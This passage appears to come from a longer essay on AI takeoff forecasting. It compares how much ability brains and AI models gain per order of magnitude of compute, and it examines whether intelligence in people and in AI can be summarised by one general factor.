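The linear form has the same problem as before. With an SD of 76%, anyone more than 1.3 SDs below average would have fewer than zero neurons, which covers everyone with an IQ below about 80, or 9% of the population. The logarithmic form avoids this, but with the same inputs it makes the genius's brain about 96 times the average size. Under the square rule, the distance from average to genius becomes 4 OOMs instead of 1.5. At Greenblatt's pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, AI would take 40 months to cover it instead of 15.

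The commenter niplav identified this choice as a crux. Intelligence might be the product of several factors, such as brain volume, synapses per neuron and the insulation of nerve fibres, so that the brain would hardly work if any of them were very low. The product of many such factors follows a log-normal distribution, as in Shockley's model of research output, so equal steps in IQ would correspond to equal multiples of computation. If the factors add instead, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, and the total follows a bell curve.

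tickybob replied that intelligence test results are close to a bell curve, which seems to favour adding. So does the genetic evidence, since very many genes each make a small contribution. But another commenter, Mo Putera, pointed out that test publishers deliberately rescale the raw results. niplav added that IQ is normally distributed by definition. The bell curve is therefore no evidence about how the underlying causes combine. The genetic evidence is better, but niplav suspects that effects which add up on the IQ scale could be the logarithms of effects that multiply on some more natural scale.

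Another commenter, Raphael Roche, objected to using neuron counts. Training could turn a useless language model into a capable one without changing its number of neurons. People gain few neurons after birth, so Roche thinks that most differences in intelligence come from how neurons are connected. His objection doesn't refute a calculation of the effect of size alone, but it does mean that a genius doesn't have 6 or 96 times an ordinary person's computing power, and that AI developers might get part of the same improvement from better training instead of larger models.

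Davidson's endpoints also depend on how publishers construct IQ scores. An IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people, not how much they can do, so the 10 points from 45 to 55 could take much more or much less computation than the 10 points from 145 to 155. His narrower span, from 70 to 125, depends less on those extremes. niplav suggests instead comparing performance on tasks with a more natural scale, such as the AI research problems in RE-Bench, where a forecaster could compare people and AI directly.

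## Do AI systems gain ability from compute at the rate brains suggest?

On exams and contests that both people and AI have taken, AI has gained about 1 SD of human ability for each OOM of effective compute. Greenblatt's version of the brain-size calculation predicts 3 to 6 SDs per OOM. At 1 SD per OOM, crossing Davidson's range from an IQ of 45 to 155 would take more than 7 OOMs instead of 2. At Greenblatt's pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, that would take about six years instead of 20 months.

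### Exams and contests

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. He converted each model's percentile among human test-takers to SDs from the average, then took the difference. He used GPT-4's results without image input, because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 SDs |
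| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

These gains average 1.2 SDs. The increase in compute is less certain, because outsiders have to estimate it. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 used around ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was probably about a tenth of the size and trained for about as long, so it was too small to be compute-optimal for that much training. A developer could have matched it with less compute, so Greenblatt puts the difference in effective compute at 10- to 30-fold, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs. The average gain is then 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

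His other comparison uses o1-preview, o1 and o3, which OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025. It trained them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Each model was about 1 SD better than the one before, both on the programming contests of the website Codeforces and on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt finds it plausible that o1 also used about ten times as much as o1-preview, which again gives about 1 SD per OOM.

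Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* contains a looser estimate from even older models. GPT-3 used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that, once AI could do 20% of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them. That makes 5 OOMs, which he reduces to 4 because developers have since learned to use compute better. If those 4 OOMs span the same range of ability as his 110 IQ points, the slope is 1.8 SDs per OOM. This estimate rests on an impression of two models, but it too is below the range Greenblatt gets from brains.

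### The game of Go

Ability rises most steeply with compute in Go. Programs can be rated on the same Elo scale as human players, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against itself.

Greenblatt read the program's progress off a published graph of one training run. Between hours 15 and 40, the program rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat better than the best. If there are between 100,000 and a million serious players, the difference is perhaps 1.9 standard deviations (SDs). Compute increased 2.7 times over the same period, so the program gained a little over 4 SDs per order of magnitude of compute.

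He settles on 2 to 4, because progress within one training run can look misleadingly fast. Developers usually make the learning steps smaller as a run goes on, which can produce a burst of improvement that a separate, longer run wouldn't show. The larger, final version of AlphaGo Zero also seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings.

Davidson used the same research in his *Takeoff speeds report* and found that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 Elo points. The part of the graph Greenblatt used implies about 1,100 points per doubling. At Davidson's rates, the same increase from 2,400 to 4,000 Elo would take 0.7 to 1.6 OOMs of compute, so the slope would be 1.2 to 2.8 SDs per OOM.

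Davidson uses Go to estimate how much compute AI needs to cross the human range. An intermediate amateur is rated about 2,800 points below the best player in the world, a gap that takes four to nine doublings of compute, or 1 to 3 OOMs, to cross. Starting just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from the game, halves this to 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. He trusts this comparison more than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3 because it uses human ratings. But AI can cross the human range in one game much more easily than in every kind of paid work.

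AlphaGo Zero also explores many possible continuations before each move. Greenblatt thinks that without this search the slope might be closer to 1 SD per OOM, the slope he found for language models.

### Newer models

More recent data cover many more models, but they are harder to put in human terms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They estimated a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, using this formula:

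score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The method resembles one that psychologists use to score intelligence tests. It assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 2.65. The calculation used no information about dates or compute, yet capability rose roughly in a straight line while developers were multiplying their compute every year. This is good evidence that ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute. The brain-size calculations assume this relationship, and a slope in SDs per OOM would mean little without it.

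We can estimate that slope in the index's own units. According to a web summary of Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. Frontier training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so effective compute has grown about 27-fold a year, or 1.4 OOMs. Dividing the index's yearly gain of 0.55 units by 1.4 gives about 0.4 units per OOM.

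Ho and colleagues also relate capability to the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete. By their formula, an increase of 0.4 units corresponds to tasks about four times as long. But they put no people on the scale, so the units can't be converted directly into SDs. A score of 130 on the published version of the index is also unrelated to an IQ of 130, despite the resemblance. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

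The index provides a rough check on Greenblatt's contest figures. It rates o1's capability at 2.28 and o3's at 2.51, a gain of 0.23 units, which is only about 60% of what one OOM of effective compute usually adds. One likely reason is that OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning more than the rest of training. If the step from o1 to o3 was equivalent to only 0.6 OOMs, a gain of 1 SD implies about 1.7 SDs per OOM. This is probably too high for AI abilities in general, because reinforcement learning helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming contest problems.

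Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. These figures use physical compute, and newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the slopes combine the two effects. We also can't convert the percentages into SDs without knowing how widely people's scores vary on the same questions.

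The missing compute figures are a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI has much less information about training compute for closed models (those not released for download), especially recent ones. The slope is therefore hardest to measure for the systems that matter most to the forecast.

### How large is the discrepancy?

Greenblatt's slope of 3 to 6 SDs is based on a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ. The causal correlation is probably closer to 0.2, which lowers the slope to between 2 and 4 SDs.

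| Evidence | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| Brain size, correlation of 0.3 | 3–6 |
| Brain size, causal correlation of 0.2 | 2–4 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, exams | 0.8–1.2 |
| o1-preview to o3, contests | about 1, perhaps 1.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt's reading | 2–4 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Davidson's Elo gains | 1.2–2.8 |

In each brain row, the lower figure assumes that training compute rises with the square of model size, and the higher figure assumes that it rises in proportion to model size. Outside Go, brains still seem to gain roughly two to four times as much as AI.

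If people gained only 1 SD of ability per OOM, a brain one SD larger than average, or about 12% larger, would add 0.05 SDs of ability, or 0.10 under the square rule. Researchers comparing siblings would then find a correlation of 0.05 to 0.10 between brain size and IQ, but they found 0.18.

### Do exam scores misstate AI ability?

The first possible explanation is a problem with how we measure AI. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that we have no interval scale for AI capability. On an interval scale, each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without one, a jump in a benchmark score could reflect a small gain in ability or a large one. Human standard deviations don't solve this problem, because they describe how people rank against each other.

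The people who take these exams aren't typical either. Law school candidates probably differ less in ability than the whole population does. If their IQs have an SD of 10 points instead of 15, a gain of 1.2 SDs on the LSAT equals only 0.8 SDs in the population. Contestants on Codeforces and the AIME are even more select. Correcting for this would make AI's slope shallower and the discrepancy larger. Removing any exam questions, or close copies of them, that were in the training data would have the same effect if they helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5.

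Other errors make AI's gains look too small. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4 was close to the top score on one of the exams, which left little room for improvement. Exams also test a mix of skills, some easier for AI than others. AI might improve very quickly at each skill but at different times, so its total score would rise slowly.

Errors in the compute estimate are unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5. A gain of 1.2 SDs would equal 3 SDs per OOM only if GPT-4 had used 2.5 times as much. To match even the bottom of the causal range, 2 SDs per OOM, it would have to have used only 4 times as much.

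### Why do people differ so much when their brains don't?

In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes a related puzzle about people. Scaling laws relate the size of an AI model to its loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. For most kinds of model, the loss falls along a power law:

loss = *L*₀ + *A* × *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model. *L*₀ is a floor that no model's loss can get below, and *A* and α are constants. If α is 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the part of the loss above the floor. Making it 1.6 times larger, which matches the range of brain sizes that includes about 95% of people, would reduce that part by only 13%.

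If brains follow similar laws, people should all be about equally capable. Yet, as Millidge says, people three standard deviations above the average IQ produce most intellectual advances, while people three below it struggle with simple problems. Some savants can also do enormous calculations in their heads or remember almost everything they see, apparently because of small differences in brain structure.

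Tiny differences in loss may matter a great deal. We can observe which tasks a person can do but not their loss, and many tasks may become possible within a narrow band of loss around the human level. Alternatively, people's abilities may be similar and only look different because psychologists build IQ tests from tasks that some people can do and others can't, leaving out the countless tasks that almost everyone can do and those that nobody can. Millidge thinks this is part of the answer, but he doubts that it explains why some people can advance technology and others can't.

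The AI record is evidence against both of these as full explanations. If the whole human range were a narrow band of loss, AI should have crossed it with a small increase in compute. Instead, each SD has taken about a tenfold increase. At that rate, the gap between IQs of 70 and 130 is equivalent to 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, so people must differ a great deal in something other than brain size.

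Millidge suggests that harmful mutations help explain why people differ in intelligence. Everyone carries some, and they might add noise to the signals between neurons. Noise would do little harm to a task the brain completes in one pass, such as recognising an object, but it would build up over a long chain of reasoning. Noise would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since a brain with noisier signals has to collect them for longer to be equally sure of what they indicate. On this view, someone with no harmful mutations would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and an AI that used its computation as well as that person's brain would start well above the human range.

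Millidge also considers whether people's brains differ in basic design, but he thinks brain scans would have revealed this. A reader suggested that genes might instead set many values in the brain slightly differently in each person, much as AI developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each example. A poor choice of such settings can ruin a model of any size. Millidge agreed that this was more likely than a difference in design. The same reader thought that motivation mattered at least as much, because a child who finds numbers fascinating spends years practising with them. Millidge was less convinced, since people's abilities in different subjects tend to rise and fall together whatever their interests.

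Another reader compared people to training runs in which all the settings are slightly altered and some of the chips multiply wrongly. Size would still matter among such runs, but other differences would hide most of its effect. This fits the brain-scan evidence, in which brain size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ.

#### Do larger brains also learn better?

Differences in learning efficiency can solve Millidge's puzzle without explaining why ability rises so steeply with brain size. If efficient learners are no more likely than others to have large brains, differences in efficiency widen the gaps in ability between people but leave the average effect of brain size unchanged. They make that effect larger only if larger brains also tend to learn more efficiently.

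At AI's rate of 1 SD per OOM, a gain of 0.2 SDs takes 58% more effective compute. A brain 12% larger supplies 12% more compute, or 25% more under the square rule. The rest could come from learning that is 26% to 41% more efficient. If a tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to 1 SD of ability, that learning advantage is only 0.10 to 0.15 SDs, so a weak tendency for large brains to be good learners would be enough.

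Good health could produce that tendency, since mutations that stunt the brain may also make it noisier. In that case, a forecaster should ignore the extra ability, as with the effects of ageing. But general health doesn't fit the genetic evidence on head size and birth weight, and it would have to vary enough between siblings to produce half or more of their correlation. Mutations that affect mainly the brain are a better explanation, and probably account for some of the discrepancy.

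### Do brains make better use of extra capacity?

Brains may gain more from being larger. Whether that is likely depends partly on why size should matter at all, which Scott Alexander discusses on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In a typical IQ question, people have to work out which shape is missing from a grid. It isn't obvious how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion would help anyone do this within a minute.

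Alexander's best explanation for why more neurons help with the puzzle is that everyone has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in. Each neuron has to help represent several concepts at once, which researchers call superposition, and this makes each concept less precise. Neurons in a larger brain have to share less, so it can search through possible solutions more accurately before it loses track of the problem. Room for more facts would not explain the advantage, because the puzzle requires hardly any. Neither would room for more patterns from earlier puzzles, because someone who practises thousands of them improves only a little and still does worse than a genius who has seen far fewer.

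A friend of his adds that a system with more parts can represent more complicated relationships, just as short line segments can follow a curve more closely than long ones. The friend also suggests that having more parts than the problem needs helps the learner find the right answer sooner, especially when the data are noisy, because many different combinations of parts can represent that answer.

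Most of this applies equally to AI models, so it explains why size helps both but not why it should help brains more. The point about spare parts is an exception. People learn language from far fewer words than AI models do, and spare capacity might let larger brains benefit from their size without extra data. No one has tested this in people.

Larger brains do more computation each time they think, which may also help. AlphaGo Zero's slope may be steep for a similar reason, since the program used extra computation to search before every move.

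Greenblatt expects AI's slope to move closer to the brain's as systems become strongly superhuman. The step from o1 to o3 shows little sign of this. By his figures, o3 gained no more per OOM of compute than GPT-4 had, although it was much stronger. But o3 was still far from strongly superhuman. Even at 1.7 SDs per OOM, its slope would be below the 2 to 4 SDs that brains suggest.

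## Is intelligence one dimension, in people or in AI?

Davidson's calculation matches weak and strong AI to people with IQs of 45 and 155, so it relies on a scalar model, which describes a system's intelligence with one number. One number summarises people's intelligence fairly well because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. AI systems' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated, often more strongly than people's scores on different tests. But AI has different strengths and weaknesses from people, so a number that ranks AI systems may not measure the same thing as a number that ranks people.

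### How a general factor is extracted

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, accounted for it.

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles, with these invented correlations:

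| | Arithmetic | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | – | 0.30 |

Factor analysis looks for one unseen quantity that could produce all these correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that quantity. If the tests are related only through the factor, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Calling the loadings *v*, *a* and *s*:

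*va* = 0.42, *vs* = 0.35, *as* = 0.30

Multiplying *va* by *vs* and dividing by *as* leaves *v*², which is 0.42 × 0.35 ÷ 0.30, or 0.49. So *v*, the loading for vocabulary, is 0.7, and the other loadings are 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for shapes. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 49%, 36% and 25% of the variation in the three tests, an average of 37%. A person's *g* score is a weighted sum of their three results, in which vocabulary counts most.

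Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most total variation. That total includes variation that belongs to only one test, so the figure is higher, 57% in the example. Even three unrelated tests would give 33%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in real human data the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

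Three tests can't show that there is only one factor, because three correlations are just enough to work out three loadings. With four or more tests, there are more correlations than loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit. In human data, a single factor usually leaves some of the correlation between tests unexplained. In his survey of factor studies, John Carroll therefore arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

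### What produces the general factor in people?

Spearman thought that *g* was a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. On these accounts, people differ in one underlying trait that affects their scores on every test.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has thousands of independent processes and each test uses a random selection of them. Two tests are then correlated because they use some of the same processes. If they use fractions *p* and *q* of the total, their correlation is about √(*pq*). If vocabulary uses 49% of the processes, arithmetic 36% and shapes 25%, the correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, as in the table.

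A newer version, process overlap theory, also attributes the correlations to processes that tests share. Mutualism instead proposes that abilities strengthen each other as a child develops, so abilities that began separately end up correlated. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from a mathematics lesson.

The general factor is well established. Krakauer cites research in which *g* scores from different sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95, and *g* also predicts job performance and education. But we can't tell from this which account is right. If *g* were only the total of many small processes, two large sets of tests would still give nearly the same total.

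The evidence on brain size fits any of these accounts. If a larger brain slightly improves thousands of separate processes, people with larger brains will score higher on most tests. The takeoff argument depends on extra computation improving AI's abilities together, as extra brain size seems to improve people's, so it could hold even if *g* isn't a single thing in the brain.

A more serious limitation is that *g*, like IQ, only compares members of a population with each other. If everyone became twice as good at arithmetic, the correlations between tests wouldn't change, and neither would anyone's *g* score. An ability that everyone has to the same degree can't appear in *g*, however important it is.

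A different population can also have a different factor. If enough pocket calculators were added to the people taking the three tests, the correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary would become negative, because calculators would get every arithmetic question right and every vocabulary question wrong. The old *g* scores would still rank the people, but they wouldn't be a useful measure of the calculators. We therefore can't assume that a scale derived from people extends to AI.

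### General factors in AI

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the performance of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variation. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, with a correlation of about 0.6, though each further increase in size helped less. Ilić and Gignac questioned whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement. A student who has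 studied every subject can do well in all of them, and language models have been trained on a large part of what people have written.

Most later analyses also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a July 2026 leaderboard and also finds only one factor larger than chance would produce. Zhu's sample contains 96 configurations, some of which are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

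| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These shares are all higher than the 40–60% typical of people. But *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement between Burnell's three factors and Ilić's one as a sign that AI research doesn't yet meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people. A dominant factor could arise partly because AI researchers have written many versions of the same test.

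A general factor is still useful if it predicts how models will do on something new. Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried this with "observational scaling laws". They used a few principal components of a model's benchmark scores, instead of its size or training compute, to predict its performance on other tasks.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tested his method on 19 sets of reasoning problems. He left out one set at a time, fitted the predictions to the weakest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.5 when he used components from the other sets and 3.6 when he used only model size. The components predicted better on all 19 sets, so models' scores have more in common than the effect of size.

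Zhu asked whether one number also predicts benchmarks based on paid work, such as GDPval, which tests professional tasks. The average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation on these benchmarks. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but this advantage disappeared with another type of statistical model. Summarizing the scores of AI systems on that leaderboard as one number therefore loses fairly little information. This is good evidence for ranking AI systems by a single index, but it doesn't show how much human work a system with a given score can do.

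### How separate skills can look like one

AI's stronger general factor doesn't show that its abilities are more unified than ours. Phones sold since 2010 would also have a strong general factor, because cameras, screens and storage all improved together, even though a better camera doesn't give a phone more storage.

Suppose developers raise models' scores in mathematics and image recognition by 10 points a year each. Apart from this trend, the two skills are unrelated, and each score varies around its trend with an SD of 5 points. If the sample contains models released evenly over three years, the trend spreads scores evenly over 30 points. That gives a variance (the SD squared) of 30² ÷ 12, or 75. The separate variation adds 5², or 25, so:

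correlation = trend variance ÷ total variance = 75 ÷ (75 + 25) = 0.75

The first component of twelve benchmarks like these would explain (1 + 11 × 0.75) ÷ 12, or 77%, of the variation. This is almost as high as in Zhu's data, although the twelve skills share nothing except that developers kept improving all of them. If all the models had come out within a single year, the correlation would be only 0.25 and the first component would explain 31%. Including models from different years raises the correlation, which is the reverse of what range restriction does in studies of students and scientists.

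When Krakauer subtracted the trend for the 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting for it reduced the factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is too small to be sure that this share really fell, since the change could be anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation between his 19 sets of problems fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

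The trend over time probably explains part of AI's general factor, but a good deal remains after adjusting for release date. Some of the remainder may still come from scale, because developers release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones do better on almost everything.

The shares also depend on technical choices. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor explains 72% of the shared variation, and he calls it a proxy for model size. His preferred model, which includes size and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, gives factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. Using the curve without size gives nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. A similar conversion had the opposite effect in Zhu's data, raising the largest factor's share to 92%. A figure such as 72% is therefore poor evidence of how unified AI's abilities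 are.

Krakauer argues that AI is becoming less unified as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group has just four models, and Zhu found a very strong factor in a much larger sample from 2026.

Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He sees this as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But removing a component that weights five tests almost equally forces the remainders of each model's scores to sum to about zero. A model that is above its expected score on one test must be below it on others, so the average correlation among the five remainders is about −0.25 whatever the models are like. His better evidence is that two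 pairs of benchmarks are still positively correlated after he removes only the time trend. Advanced mathematics correlates with difficult science questions, and simple arithmetic problems correlate with programming.

### Does AI improve at everything together?

If every useful skill improves with effective compute, a forecaster can use effective compute as a single measure of AI capability, even if the skills are separate. It may therefore not matter to the forecast whether the general factor comes from scale. But the forecast does depend on whether all the skills will keep improving, and whether they do so without separate work on each.

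Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they improve many at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, but AI's performance on work that nobody trains it to do would keep up with the rest only in the deep world.

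Epoch AI's own data slightly favor the contingent world. The first component accounts for about half of the variation in the scores behind its capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on a weaker second component. They were good at agentic tasks, which involve many steps of work with software, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents. However, the second component is barely larger than chance would produce, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

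If mathematics and programming were quite separate abilities for AI, scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly than scores on a mathematics benchmark and a programming one. In another analysis, Epoch AI found no such pattern, with a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. This favours the deep world, but Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend on which models were tested on each benchmark. Models released years apart differ on almost every task.

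*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of size and training more directly, using over 4,000 openly available models. It divides their scores on six benchmarks into a general factor and a part specific to each benchmark, then estimates how each changes when a model has ten times as many parameters. The general factor rises by 1.05 units. The part specific to MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, rises by 0.52, and no other specific part rises by more than 0.13.

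Training after the initial stage had a different effect. Models trained to follow instructions did much better (by 1.82 units) on the part of performance specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but worse (by 1.03 units) on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Hardy and colleagues conclude that scaling is "a vector, not a scalar". Developers chose which models to train in each way, so the differences might have other causes, and the MuSR result was less consistent across the analyses. Still, the pattern suggests that the world is partly deep and partly contingent, since making a model larger helps with nearly everything, while specialised training helps mainly with its target and can make other things worse.

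Some qualities of AI models don't rise together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, so the study used three factors. How strictly a model refused harmful requests had almost no correlation (0.01) with how truthful it was. These results show that factor analysis of AI doesn't always produce one dominant dimension, especially for qualities that developers adjust separately. They don't show that abilities are separate, because the benchmarks measure what models are disposed to do as well as what they can do.

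### How uneven is current AI?

All of these studies compare AI systems only with each other, so they can't show whether AI has the same strengths and weaknesses as people. When people take the same tests, a single ranking doesn't work, because the same model can score above the average person on one test and below them on another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, skilled people from outside the field score about 22%, which is below chance, while experts in the field score about 81% and the best models about 95%. But most people can solve nearly all the puzzles in the original ARC-AGI benchmark, which involve inferring an abstract rule from a few coloured grids, and many of the models that do well on science do badly on them.

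The best systems have also been improving at puzzles. By August 2026 they had probably passed the average person on tests of them, but experts still seemed to be ahead. The systems were roughly level with a capable generalist on long computer tasks, and had passed every group of people tested on scientific knowledge. The science results partly reflect how much a model can remember, and don't show that AI is better than experts at doing science.

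Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring such unevenness with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which builds on Carroll's hierarchy of broad and narrow abilities. According to Krakauer, they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the theory to make this comparison. A forecaster can then look at each ability instead of relying on benchmarks that may mostly measure the same thing.

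Scoring an AI on human categories of ability works best if the result is kept as a profile rather than an average. Suppose one AI scores 60 out of 100 on each of ten abilities, and another scores 100 on six and zero on four, so both average 60. The second would be far better at work that needs only its six strengths, but useless for any job that also needs one of the other four abilities. Human categories are also based on how people differ, so they may leave out weaknesses that no ordinary adult has and strengths that only machines have.

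### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. They build on Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI will progress from narrow ability to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence.

One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. By this definition, an intelligence is more general when it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. To turn this into one number, someone would have to list all the goals and environments and decide how much each one counts. Different lists and weights could be equally reasonable but rank the same systems differently, and nothing about intelligence itself would determine which to use.

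Humans learn languages easily, but they have poor working memories, are slow at arithmetic and can't detect electric fields in water, as some fish can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that treating our own pattern of strengths as the standard for general intelligence favours our species without a good reason. They call the human pattern "familiar intelligence" and AI's pattern "strange intelligence". AI combines abilities far above ours with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single kind of task.

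Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers, AI systems that label pictures. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who take such mistakes as proof that the systems don't understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that we lack intelligence. On their view, we can't judge a system's general ability from one absurd error or a high score on an IQ test.

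We can infer something about a person's other abilities from their score on a few tests because those abilities are correlated in people. We can't do this for an AI unless the same abilities are also correlated in AI, which is a serious objection to giving AI an IQ. Someone with an IQ of 155 can almost certainly count the objects in a picture, but we couldn't infer this about an AI from its score on the same test.

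The argument is weaker as an objection to every use of a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a linear scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated, and they cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that this is true of people. The positive manifold is strong evidence against that view, at least for the abilities that mental tests measure. Scores on AI benchmarks are even more closely correlated, so a single index can still be a useful summary of what the benchmarks cover, although they leave out much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, such as grasping objects and responding to emotions.

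### When is one mind simply more capable?

A scale can be arbitrary and still allow some obvious comparisons. A cargo ship is plainly larger than a person, for example, even though "largeness" could mean height, weight or volume. The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes this point by quoting *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper that pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Its mock argument is that largeness has no single meaning, people vary on every measure of it, and any machine will presumably be larger than a person in some ways and smaller in others.

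The ship is an easy case because it is ahead on every reasonable measure, so it ranks higher however we weight them. When one thing is ahead on some measures and behind on others, some choice of weights will always reverse the ranking. A six-metre ladder is longer than a car but much lighter, so which is larger depends on whether we care about length or mass.

A system that is behind on one or two abilities can still have a clear overall lead. Suppose an AI is 2 SDs better than people at nine abilities and 3 SDs worse at a tenth. With equal weights, its average lead is 1.5 SDs. People would rank higher only if the tenth ability had more than 40% of the total weight. That weighting would be hard to defend in a general measure of intelligence, though it might be right for a job that depends mainly on the tenth ability.

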